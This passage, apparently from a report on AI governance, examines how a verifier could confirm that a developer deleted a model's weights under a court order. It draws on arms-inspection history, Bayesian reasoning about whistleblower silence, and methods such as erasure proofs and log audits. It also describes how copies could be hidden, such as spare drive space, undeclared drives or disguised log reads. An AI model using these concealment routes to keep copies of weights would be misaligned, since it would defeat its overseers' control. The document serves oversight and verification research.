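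Lie detectors do little to solve these difficulties. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. A polygraph test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people. Because the test fails 80 per cent of spies and about 16 per cent of innocent people, a failed test would give the verifier a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is some evidence in theory. In practice, people can learn to beat the test, and the Soviet spy Aldrich Ames passed two while working for the CIA. Judging by a person's manner is worse. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly told lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

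### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

Many people in Iraq told inspectors the truth about destroying weapons, but very few outsiders believed them. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and give them up under international supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would oversee this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme.

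Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. That summer, after inspectors proved more intrusive than it had expected, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. It blew up missiles, buried bombs and poured away biological agents, and it gave inspectors few records of how much it had disposed of and where. In August the Security Council demanded that Iraq stop moving or destroying weapons without permission, but most of the damage to the evidence had already been done.

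Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical weapons, but it denied having made biological weapons until 1995. After that, any Iraqi official who told inspectors that the weapons were gone represented a government that had lied about having them.

UNSCOM could check the claim about missiles quite well. Iraq had imported 819 from the Soviet Union, so inspectors knew the starting number, and they could dig up the remains and count engines. They eventually accounted for 817. The claim about anthrax was much harder to check because Iraq had made the anthrax itself. Iraq said that it had produced about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991. Inspectors had no foreign supplier who could confirm how much Iraq had produced, and they could not tell from contaminated soil whether all of it had been destroyed.

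### What Hussein Kamel said

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan, where Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, and two colleagues interviewed him on August 22. According to UNSCOM's notes of the meeting, Kamel said he had ordered the weapons destroyed: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He added that Iraq had kept the blueprints and moulds it would need to make missiles again.

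He was an unusually good witness because he had been in charge, he was out of Saddam's reach, and a defector who wants foreign support usually gains more by describing a threat than by denying one. But he had a long record of deceiving inspectors, and he may have hoped to lead Iraq himself. Days before the interview, the Iraqi government had taken inspectors to a farm he owned, where they found boxes holding hundreds of thousands of pages about the weapons programmes. Iraq blamed him for hiding them.

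Even a fair-minded inspector could therefore have remained doubtful. Suppose she had thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Iraq still had weapons, and that Kamel was twice as likely to say they were gone if they were gone than if they were not. His statement would have lowered her estimate only to about 67 per cent.

American officials cited Kamel's defection as proof that Iraq could deceive inspectors, but rarely mentioned that he had also said the weapons no longer existed. UNSCOM kept its notes confidential, and it was only weeks before the 2003 invasion that *Newsweek* revealed what he had said. By then his evidence was more than seven years old. Nobody could ask him what Iraq had done since, because he had gone home in February 1996 and members of his clan had killed him within days.

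### The interviews of 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 as the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix. The Security Council had given them nearly all the formal powers an interviewer could want. They could interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad, and take the person's family out of the country too.

The witnesses were afraid of their own government. Blix told the Security Council on January 27, 2003 that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or meeting at a government office. He suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. By March 7 UNMOVIC had asked 38 people, and ten had agreed to its terms. Nobody had gone abroad for an interview by the time the inspectors left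 that month.

A scientist with a government official beside him would have said that the weapons were gone whether or not they were, so the likelihood ratio of his statement was close to 1. Statements from a hundred scientists in the same position would have added almost nothing, because the same government controlled what they could all say.

In February Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list because inspectors could at last question people separately about a particular event. But although the list was an honest effort to help, it made Iraq's lack of records look more suspicious. Blix later remarked that if Iraq could name the participants in such detail, it must surely have records of the quantities too.

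Inspectors also went back to the burial pits. Iraq said it had filled 157 R-400 bombs with biological agents and destroyed them in 1991. UNMOVIC reported in May 2003 that 128 had been accounted for. Blix had explained in March that even a perfect count at the pit would show only how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, not how many it had made. Similarly, a verifier who watches a developer wipe a server would still have to establish how many copies of the model the developer had made.

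### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. In its final report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Kamel had been right about the main point, and Curveball had invented the laboratories that impressed many officials.

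The group also discovered why some honest answers had sounded false. Scientists had dumped anthrax close to one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and hid this from the UN because they feared his reaction. They had destroyed the anthrax, as they claimed, but they lied about where, and inspectors found that their story did not fit the evidence. An engineer who broke a company rule while properly wiping the weights might be tempted to lie in a similar way. A verifier can reduce this risk by promising not to report minor misconduct to the engineer's employer.

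Saddam made matters worse because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he surprised his own generals shortly before the war by telling them that Iraq had none. Some senior officials apparently still believed that another part of the government was hiding weapons. If inspectors had persuaded one of these officials to speak freely, he could have told them, sincerely but falsely, that Iraq still had them.

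The destruction was also slightly incomplete. C. J. Chivers reported in *The New York Times* in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs since the invasion, all made before 1991. Many were corroded and they did not amount to a usable arsenal, although some injured the soldiers who handled them. So Kamel's statement was accurate about Iraq's military strength but not about every shell. For a deletion order, accuracy about every copy matters more, because a forgotten copy of the weights would not decay as many of the shells did.

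### South Africa and its uranium

South Africa also destroyed its nuclear weapons in secret, but inspectors largely believed its account. It had built six bombs and begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990, and technicians finished the main work in 1991, the year South Africa joined the treaty that bars most states from having such weapons. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

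He had also ordered staff to destroy the weapons' design documents, which could have left the IAEA in much the same position as UNSCOM. But South Africa still had the enriched uranium from the bombs, along with the daily operating records of the plant that had produced it. Uranium cannot be copied, and what goes into an enrichment plant has to come out somewhere:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the waste.

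Each bomb contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a hidden one would have left a gap in these figures. Early calculations suggested a discrepancy, which the inspectors resolved using the records and further analysis. They also visited the former weapons sites, examined dismantlement records and remaining parts, and questioned current and former staff. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the declared stock was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme remained.

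South Africa had advantages besides its records. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation and let inspectors go anywhere they had a reason to visit. His scientists had no cause to fear prison or worse for answering questions. Iraq might have struggled to convince anyone even with orderly records, because inspectors would have suspected that officials had forged them.

Inspectors have no equivalent of the uranium equation for an AI model, because making an extra copy uses up nothing they could measure. The nearest substitute is a log of every time somebody writes the weights to a disk, starting on the day the developer first saves them. If the log shows 60 copies and engineers can document the deletion of 59, the inspector knows to ask about the remaining one. Someone who can edit the log can hide a copy from this check, so an outside firm should keep a duplicate of the log.

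De Klerk appointed a retired professor, Wynand Mouton, as an independent auditor to check that staff accounted for all the uranium as South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons. A court could likewise appoint an auditor on the day it issues a deletion order, and forbid the developer to delete anything until the auditor arrives. The auditor would save the logs, watch each deletion and have the engineers sign a record the same day, while they still remember details such as which drive failed. In Ruth's case, an auditor who compared the company's storage bills with its list in November would probably have noticed the backup account a month before she did.

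## Deciding what silence shows

Suppose a year has passed since a deletion order and nobody at the AI developer has reported a hidden copy. The officers have signed their certificates, and every engineer who answered questions described an ordinary deletion. The company's lawyers ask the court to close the case, arguing that somebody would have talked by now if a copy existed. Whether they are right depends on how many people would know about a copy and how likely each would be to report it.

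### Counting the people who kept quiet

Suppose n people would know about a copy if there were one, and each would report it within the year with probability q, whatever the others did. The chance that all of them keep quiet is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5 per cent, three people all keep quiet about 86 per cent of the time, and 30 people about 21 per cent of the time. Suppose the verifier began with a 20 per cent estimate that the developer kept a copy, and that nobody makes a false report when there is none. After a year of silence from three people, the estimate is

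(0.20 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 × 0.86 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 18 per cent.

For 30 people, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent.

How much silence shows depends on how many people would know about a copy (n), not on how many work for the company. A developer with 5,000 employees may have a copy that only two of them know about, and the silence of the other 4,998 is no evidence that the copy doesn't exist. The verifier will rarely know n. If it thinks a copy is equally likely to be known to three people or to 30, silence lowers its estimate of the probability that a copy exists to about 12 per cent. If there is a copy, the odds are now about four to one that only three people know about it.

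So the lawyers have a good argument if the company is accused of continuing to train the model, which would have occupied many people, but a poor one if somebody may have put the weights on a drive.

### When everyone has the same reason to keep quiet

The formula treats each person's decision as a separate roll of the dice. Colleagues share an employer, a legal system and often a set of opinions, so whatever silences one of them may silence them all. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody can speak, however many people know, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance of silence is then

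0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table shows the verifier's estimate after a year of silence, starting from 20 per cent with q at 5 per cent.

| People who would know | If they decide independently | If there is a 30% chance that nobody can speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% |
| 30 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 7% |

If the witnesses were independent, the silence of 300 people would practically prove that there was no copy. With the shared obstacle, the estimated probability of a copy never falls below about 7 per cent, however many people are silent, because they might all be silent for the same reason.

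Fear is the most obvious shared obstacle, because when a company dismisses one person for talking to outsiders, everyone else soon hears about it. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) models a way for employees to overcome this together. Each submits a signed statement in confidence, and a trusted administrator releases the statements only if enough people have joined. Retaliation gets harder as more people sign, because an employer has limited time, money and political capital. The scheme needs committed people who will sign first and a threshold that the group can reach.

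Thirty engineers on a forbidden training run might manage that. It would do little for two people who know about a stored copy, because they have no larger group to hide in and the verifier needs only one report. It also conflicts with a reward that goes only to the first informant, which gives each engineer a reason to leave the list and report first.

Loyalty works differently, because it lowers q for each person. If choosing loyal confidants reduces q from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the silence of 30 people lowers the verifier's estimate only to 16 per cent, instead of to 5. The selection is never perfect, though, and a misjudged colleague who refuses to take part becomes a witness with no stake in keeping the secret.

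The staff may also agree that the order was wrong. Suppose q is 1 per cent if they think it foolish and 9 per cent if they think it sensible, and the verifier cannot tell which they think. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 5 per cent. But silence from 30 people now leaves the estimated chance of a breach at about 9 per cent, because silence also suggests that the staff think the order foolish and are less likely to report a breach. A verifier should therefore find out what employees think of the order before relying much on their silence.

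### Grimes's estimate of how long secrets last

The 5 per cent in these examples is a guess. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure from secrets that came out. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing could not have lasted. His formula for the chance that a secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

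N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes assumed that each secret he studied had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and solved for the lowest p consistent with that.

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
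| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest of these values, Grimes calculated that a secret has a 5 per cent chance of coming out within five years if about 2,500 people know it, within ten years if 1,257 do, and within a century if 125 do.

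The study's formula implies that a hidden copy known to only a few people would probably stay secret, although people sometimes cite the study as proof that somebody always talks. If three people know about the copy for ten years, the chance of exposure is 0.01 per cent at the lowest p and 0.7 per cent at the highest. With 30 people and the highest p, it is still only 7 per cent.

The mathematics needed repair. Where the number of conspirators changed over time, Grimes had multiplied the current year's risk by the whole period, so the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as its keepers died. Readers attacked the equations within days in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and one called the input values "completely unsupportable". In his *Correction* (2016), published that March, Grimes added up the risk year by year instead:

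L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The results for a constant number of people did not change. For a one-off event whose participants gradually die, he revised the 5 per cent threshold from around 650 people to around 1,328 for a ten-year period. Oddly, the formula still never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, even for a secret that a billion people know, because φ cannot exceed 1. This cap does not affect the results for small groups.

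The inputs are a more serious problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. Omitting those makes p look too high. Grimes also used the headcount of whole agencies, which makes p look too low, as he intended. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff understood PRISM, p would be a hundred times larger. Nobody knows which error is bigger.

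Hagen also objects to the length Grimes used for the Tuskegee study. The study ran from 1932 to 1972, but Grimes counted only from 1947, on the grounds that it became unethical once doctors had penicillin. Counting all 40 years would reduce p to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen adds that many of the staff apparently went on believing the study was justified. Its results appeared in medical journals throughout, so thousands of people could have objected without leaking anything, but very few did.

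### Reports that nobody acted on

Grimes assumed that a single leak ends a secret. Hagen's best evidence against this comes from Grimes's own examples. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, revealed that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little happened until 2013, when Edward Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun complained repeatedly about the Tuskegee study before he managed to expose it. A group that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about the study to two national newspapers without result. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors.

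A verifier that looked only at outcomes would have recorded years of silence in all of these cases, even though people had spoken and someone had ignored or buried what they said. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) analyses how this happens in Britain's health service, where several people can agree to reject a valid report and file it with the unsubstantiated ones. Anyone who later reads the file will think the complaint had no merit. The paper proposes investigating the suspected cover-up separately and, if it is confirmed, recording it as a cover-up. Future readers will then know that rejected complaints from that department deserve a second look, even if nobody settles the original complaint.

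### How often employees expose fraud

Research on fraud offers far more cases than Grimes had. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, and employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of the frauds.

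The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years. The median was the same whether one person, two, or at least three took part, although frauds with more participants should come out sooner if witnesses act independently. Perhaps the organisers chose their accomplices well, or perhaps groups are better at getting around a company's controls. Rank made more difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, and those by owners and executives lasted 23. A verifier should give silence less weight when the likely culprit is someone senior.

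Organisations with a formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Some of that gap may be due to better auditing at organisations that set up such channels.

In nearly all of these cases, somebody was stealing from an employer who was glad to find out. That resembles an engineer keeping a private copy against the company's wishes. If the company itself kept the copy, corporate fraud is a closer comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues found that employees brought only 17 per cent of such frauds to light. In 45 per cent of those cases, the employee stayed unnamed. Of the employees who were named, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

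That study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies when it collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to be thorough, while journalists and investors searched the companies for similar frauds. The researchers compared how often frauds that began before the collapse were exposed at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. They found good evidence that the two groups had been equally honest beforehand, so the difference shows how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses.

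They estimate that one-third of frauds come out in normal times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. The true share may be lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

Taken together, the two studies suggest that employees expose about

0.33 × 0.17 ≈ 6 per cent

of all frauds at large companies. This is rough, since the studies define fraud in slightly different ways, and some of the journalists who got the credit may have had a secret source inside the company. But suppose there is only a 6 per cent chance that anyone at a developer would report a hidden copy. Silence then lowers a 20 per cent estimate to 19 per cent. With the study's higher figure for health care, 41 per cent, the chance of a report is about 14 per cent and silence lowers the estimate to 18, if the same one-third of frauds come out there.

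### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret than any company. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons and took effect in 1975. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the government then expanded its weapons programme instead of ending it. Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be civilian. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s.

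Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, was the first senior scientist to expose the programme from inside. He defected to Britain in October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years.

The simple model cannot explain this. If each of 60,000 people had one chance in 1,000 of giving outsiders a full account during that time, the probability that nobody would do so is about 1 in 10²⁶. But Grimes's formula, with his lowest p, gives a 4 per cent chance that 60,000 people would keep a secret for that long, and a 70 per cent chance if only 6,000 of them understood what the work was for.

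Many of the staff probably did not understand the purpose of their work, because the programme gave them cover stories about civilian research or defence against an enemy's germs and told them only what their jobs required. The scientists who did know had passed security checks, could rarely travel abroad and were watched by the KGB. The convention had also created no inspectorate they could report to.

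Some of them also thought the work was justified, so they had little reason to expose it. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

Some information did get out. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, according to a 1994 study in *Science* by Matthew Meselson and colleagues. Émigrés brought news of the outbreak to the West within months, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had defected in 1978, wrote that the military had never meant to obey the convention. American officials accused Moscow of breaking it. But neither Shevchenko nor the émigrés had worked in the programme, and some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

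Pasechnik could say what the institutes made and who ran them, and he described a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. Alibek supported his account after moving to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

An analyst in 1988 who took the lack of defectors as a sign of Soviet compliance would have been badly wrong. An AI developer's engineers can resign, fly abroad or phone a newspaper more freely than Pasechnik's colleagues could, so 60,000 of them could hardly keep such a secret. But a developer that keeps a dormant copy needs only two or three people to stay silent. If a government secretly ordered it to keep the copy, those people might also face prison for speaking, and might believe that rival states had kept copies too.

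### How to make silence more informative

A verifier cannot increase the number of people who know about a copy, but it can reduce the chance that something is keeping them all quiet. If it cuts that chance from 30 to 10 per cent, silence from 30 people lowers a 20 per cent estimate that a copy exists to about 7 per cent. At the original 30 per cent, it would have taken silence from 300 people to lower the estimate that far.

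Test reports help because they can rule out a broken reporting channel, an obstacle all employees would share. The verifier should also read the complaints the company has closed, including those it rejected, and speak to the people who made them. An anonymous survey can measure the other obstacles. Employees may exaggerate their own courage, as they probably did in the 1958 poll, but they have less reason to lie about whether they think the order was sensible or whether a colleague who reported a breach would keep her job. If most say she would lose it, the verifier should give their silence almost no weight.

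People who have left the company are especially worth interviewing. They no longer depend on the manager they might accuse, and their new colleagues may not share the old team's opinions. Suppose three people would know about a copy, one of them has left, and a private interview raises the chance that she reports it from 5 to 30 per cent. If she says nothing, the chance that all three would have kept quiet is

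0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 63 per cent,

and the verifier's estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 14. Without the interview, it would have needed the silence of nine people to learn as much.

The verifier does not know which departing staff have relevant information, so it has to interview everyone who once had access to the weights. It should interview them when they leave and again a year or two later, because someone who still holds shares she cannot sell, or who needs a reference from her old manager, may answer differently once that is no longer the case.

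Repeating the questions every year to people who have stayed adds less evidence than it seems to, because most of them will give the same answer each time. If three people each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting every year, five years of silence would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent. But a person who has kept a secret for two years has usually decided to go on keeping it. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

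But the wrongdoing often went on for much longer. Among the 19 continuing cases with a known end date, the median duration was about three years, a quarter lasted roughly eight years or more, and two lasted 26 and 38 years. If most people who report wrongdoing do so soon after they find out, some of those years probably passed before someone willing to report it found out.

The verifier should therefore time its questions to changes in who knows and what they stand to lose. A reorganisation, a round of redundancies or an offer of immunity may persuade someone who already knew to speak. A move to a new storage system creates new witnesses, because somebody has to open accounts that nobody has looked at for years. Ruth noticed her undeclared backup this way, while closing old accounts in December. If an inspector had interviewed her in November, she would have said truthfully that she knew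 of no undeclared copy.

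## Weighing testimony against technical evidence of deletion

A verifier rarely has to rely on testimony alone, because inspectors can also test the declared drives, read access logs and meter a data centre's electricity use. These methods work very well for some of the four claims in a shutdown order and hardly at all for others, so the verifier has to work out how much each claim depends on testimony.

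### Proving that a drive is empty

Suppose a developer hands over a 4-terabyte drive that used to hold the weights and says it is now empty. An inspector who browses the drive on the developer's computer learns little, because someone could have altered the software to hide files. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by setting the device a task that it can complete only if it has overwritten everything. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, devised the method in 2010 for small devices such as wireless sensors. It has four steps:

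1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory, and the device writes it over whatever was there.
2. The last part of the data, at least 128 bits, serves as a key.
3. The device uses the key to compute a short checksum of all the data that came before it, and sends the checksum back.
4. The verifier, who has kept the random data, does the same calculation and compares the results.

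In symbols, the device returns

checksum = MAC(K, R),

where R is the random data, K is the key, and MAC (a message authentication code) is a standard function whose result nobody can predict without knowing both.

To keep the weights, a device would have to save space elsewhere in its memory. It cannot compress the random data, because random data has no patterns to exploit. It also cannot compute the checksum as the data arrives and then discard the data, because the key comes last. Perito and Tsudik point out that an ordinary hash would fail because it needs no key, so a device could compute it as the data arrives without storing the data.

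In a test on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28. A 4-terabyte drive that reads and writes a gigabyte per second would need about 67 minutes to fill and another 67 to read back, which is practical.

The method assumes that the device has a known amount of memory, that nobody has modified its hardware and that no other machine is helping it. A helper could store the random data and compute the checksum while the device kept the weights. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, deal with distant helpers by timing the answers. Once the memory is full, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. If the operator has left a share f of the drive unfilled,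 the chance of answering r questions correctly is roughly

(1 − f)ʳ.

Model weights are so large that this check quickly catches anyone who keeps a copy. A compressed copy of 650 gigabytes would take up 16 per cent of the drive, and the person hiding it would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of passing 50 questions.

Timing responses is less useful in a data centre, where a helper machine may be in the next rack and can answer faster than many drives can read a block. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the drive from everything except their own equipment.

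Drives can also have space that their users cannot reach. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitization as making data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. A draft of the guide gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can address only 900. The drive uses the rest to replace worn-out cells, and old data can remain there after an overwrite. Someone who had altered the internal software of six such drives could spread a 650-gigabyte copy across their spare space. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that reading every physical block is the most reliable check on flash memory but takes far too much time and money to recommend.

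A drive costs a few hundred dollars, so a verifier with any doubts should have it shredded. Proofs of erasure are more useful for equipment that is too expensive to destroy. Neither method suits cloud storage, where a customer's files may be scattered over disks that other customers also use. NIST's draft suggests that the only workable option there may be to encrypt the files and then destroy the key. But a 256-bit key can be written in 64 characters, so anyone who has seen it could have photographed it. That makes the key even easier to copy than the weights, and the verifier would have to ask who has ever had it.

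### The eleventh drive

Suppose the developer declares ten drives, but an eleventh, undeclared drive is in an engineer's desk. Inspectors disconnect each declared drive, fill it with random data and query it 50 times, and all ten pass. The chance that the developer kept a copy on any of those ten is less than about 1 in 700, but the test doesn't cover the eleventh.

The inspectors would have obtained the same results whether or not the eleventh drive existed, so their tests provide no evidence about whether an undeclared copy exists (a likelihood ratio of 1). Repeating the tests on the ten drives would not help. NIST's draft explicitly assumes that an organisation can identify where its information is, but a dishonest developer is unlikely to help the verifier find it.

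Proofs of secure erasure have the same limit. Bursuc and colleagues allow the distant helper in their model unlimited memory, and prove only that the device being tested has no room for its old contents. The helper can keep those contents during the test and send them back afterward, so the result soon loses its value unless the verifier shreds or seals the declared drives after testing them.

Proving that a file exists is much easier than proving that it has been deleted. *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how an AI developer could regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds a particular file of weights, without revealing the contents. This would help to enforce the preservation rule in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, although an outside auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. The method cannot prove deletion, because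 a developer that fails to produce the proof may have deleted the file or may be refusing to answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main challenges of AI verification.

Recent research on deletion has mostly addressed how to remove particular data from a model or its records while keeping the model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes how to rebuild a language model as if it had never seen certain training data, and warns that deleting the data from one store does not establish that it is gone from "backups, caches, checkpoints, workflow artifacts, or other copies". *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tests whether an assistant still discloses records deleted from its memory. Neither paper offers a way to show that every copy of a model's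 weights is gone, and no published method appears to do so.

### Logs and custody records

A verifier can learn about undeclared drives from access logs. If a log shows that somebody copied 1.3 terabytes to an unlisted drive on March 3, the verifier has a date, an account name and probably a person to question.

A clean log is weaker evidence, because its value depends on what the system records. Servers load the weights every time they restart, so a busy service may generate thousands of legitimate reads. Someone copying the weights could disguise the read as a routine restart. An administrator may also be able to edit the log. The verifier should ask the engineers which ways of reading the weights leave no entry, then try a few of them.

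Custody records track each drive by serial number from purchase to shredder. If a developer bought 400 drives and can account for only 399, inspectors know to look for the missing one. But if an engineer bought a drive with her own money, inspectors won't find it from these records, because it was never entered in them.

A better approach is to make copying difficult before any order exists. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a data centre with strong security and then monitor that data centre closely. Suppose a data centre limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day. A 650-gigabyte copy would take 65 days to leave, which gives security staff many chances to notice. But this evidence covers only the period when the limit was in force, so a court that imposes the limit along with the deletion order learns nothing about copies that left earlier.

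### Chips and electricity

Monitoring chips and power can reveal that someone is running a model. A server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so a training run on 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts, which is hard to hide in a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. A large model serving a few users might need only two servers, or 20 kilowatts, which is 0.02 per cent of the total and easily lost among ordinary fluctuations. Power monitoring cannot detect a copy of the model stored on an unplugged drive, because the drive uses no power.

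Power readings also reveal little about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell permitted from forbidden work by power use alone if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. Several newer methods examine the calculations themselves. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how a verifier could repeat a calculation that a developer claims to have made and get exactly the same output. Small numerical differences between chips normally prevent this, so a dishonest developer can blame a mismatch on them. The researchers predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip. A developer that claimed to be running a permitted model while running the deleted one would then struggle to explain the mismatch.

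Other proposals would have the hardware produce the evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that protected memory on each chip could record the chip's work, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant system that could check compliance with rules automatically without showing auditors the model. Some Nvidia chips can already sign a report about the software they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that such reports are better suited to checking single chips than to checking frontier training, which uses hundreds or thousands of chips together.

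All of these methods apply to chips the verifier knows about. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a research meeting on verifying AI development, listed similar topics: confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analog sensors and formal verification. Better versions of these tools could make it very hard to run a forbidden model on a monitored chip, but they would not find a copy of the model on a hidden storage drive.

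Testimony can help explain the readings. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, points out that a failed check does not show whether someone cheated, the chip was faulty or the checking software made an error. A developer that expects inspectors to accept "malfunction" as an excuse has less to fear from being caught. The technician who repaired the server may know whether it was really broken, and her answer could turn an ambiguous reading into good evidence.

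### What each kind of evidence can do

The table compares the evidence for each claim, assuming that the verifier can inspect the developer's known sites and question its staff.

| Claim | Technical evidence | Sworn statements | Interviews | A report | Silence | What testimony can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service is off | Strong, since anyone can send a request | Add little about public access | Useful about private use by staff | Easy to check the same day | Strong for public access, since any customer could complain | Support the technical evidence |
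| Training has stopped | Good on known chips, but a skilled cheat may evade it | Useful if the engineers sign | Strong if the work needs many people | Strong, with plenty to check | Fairly strong if staff can speak freely | Replace technical proof for a time |
| The declared copies are gone | Strong if inspectors test or shred the drives | Useful for matching drives to the list | Useful if the wiping came before the inspectors | Can reveal a swapped drive | Weak | Support the technical evidence |
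| No undeclared copy exists | Close to none for a dormant copy | Weak | Weak if only one person knows | Can refute the claim | Very weak if few people know | Refute the claim, but not prove it |

Testimony can substitute for technical evidence about training because a large run involves so many people, who would all have to rehearse carefully to deny it convincingly. This will become less true as automation reduces the number of engineers. It also depends on the staff being free to speak, which Iraq's scientists were not.

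Inspectors who arrive after a developer has wiped its drives can confirm that the drives are empty, but only the people who did the work can say what was on them. The inspectors then have to rely on testimony about something they could have checked themselves by arriving earlier.

Neither technical evidence nor testimony can prove that no dormant, undeclared copy exists. Combining them does not change this, because one other person could have made a copy that was not on the shredded drives and that the honest engineers do not know about.

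### Can people replace instruments?

The main writers on this question all wanted to use both people and instruments, but they gave people different roles. Portnoy wanted citizen reporting to serve at first "primarily as an auxiliary", while satellites and other conventional methods provided the main assurance. Governments could rely on it more as they gained experience of handling reports together. He worried that if they relied on it too soon, a rival might insist on inspecting a site because of one report, the accused government might suspect spying and refuse, and the dispute could destroy the treaty.

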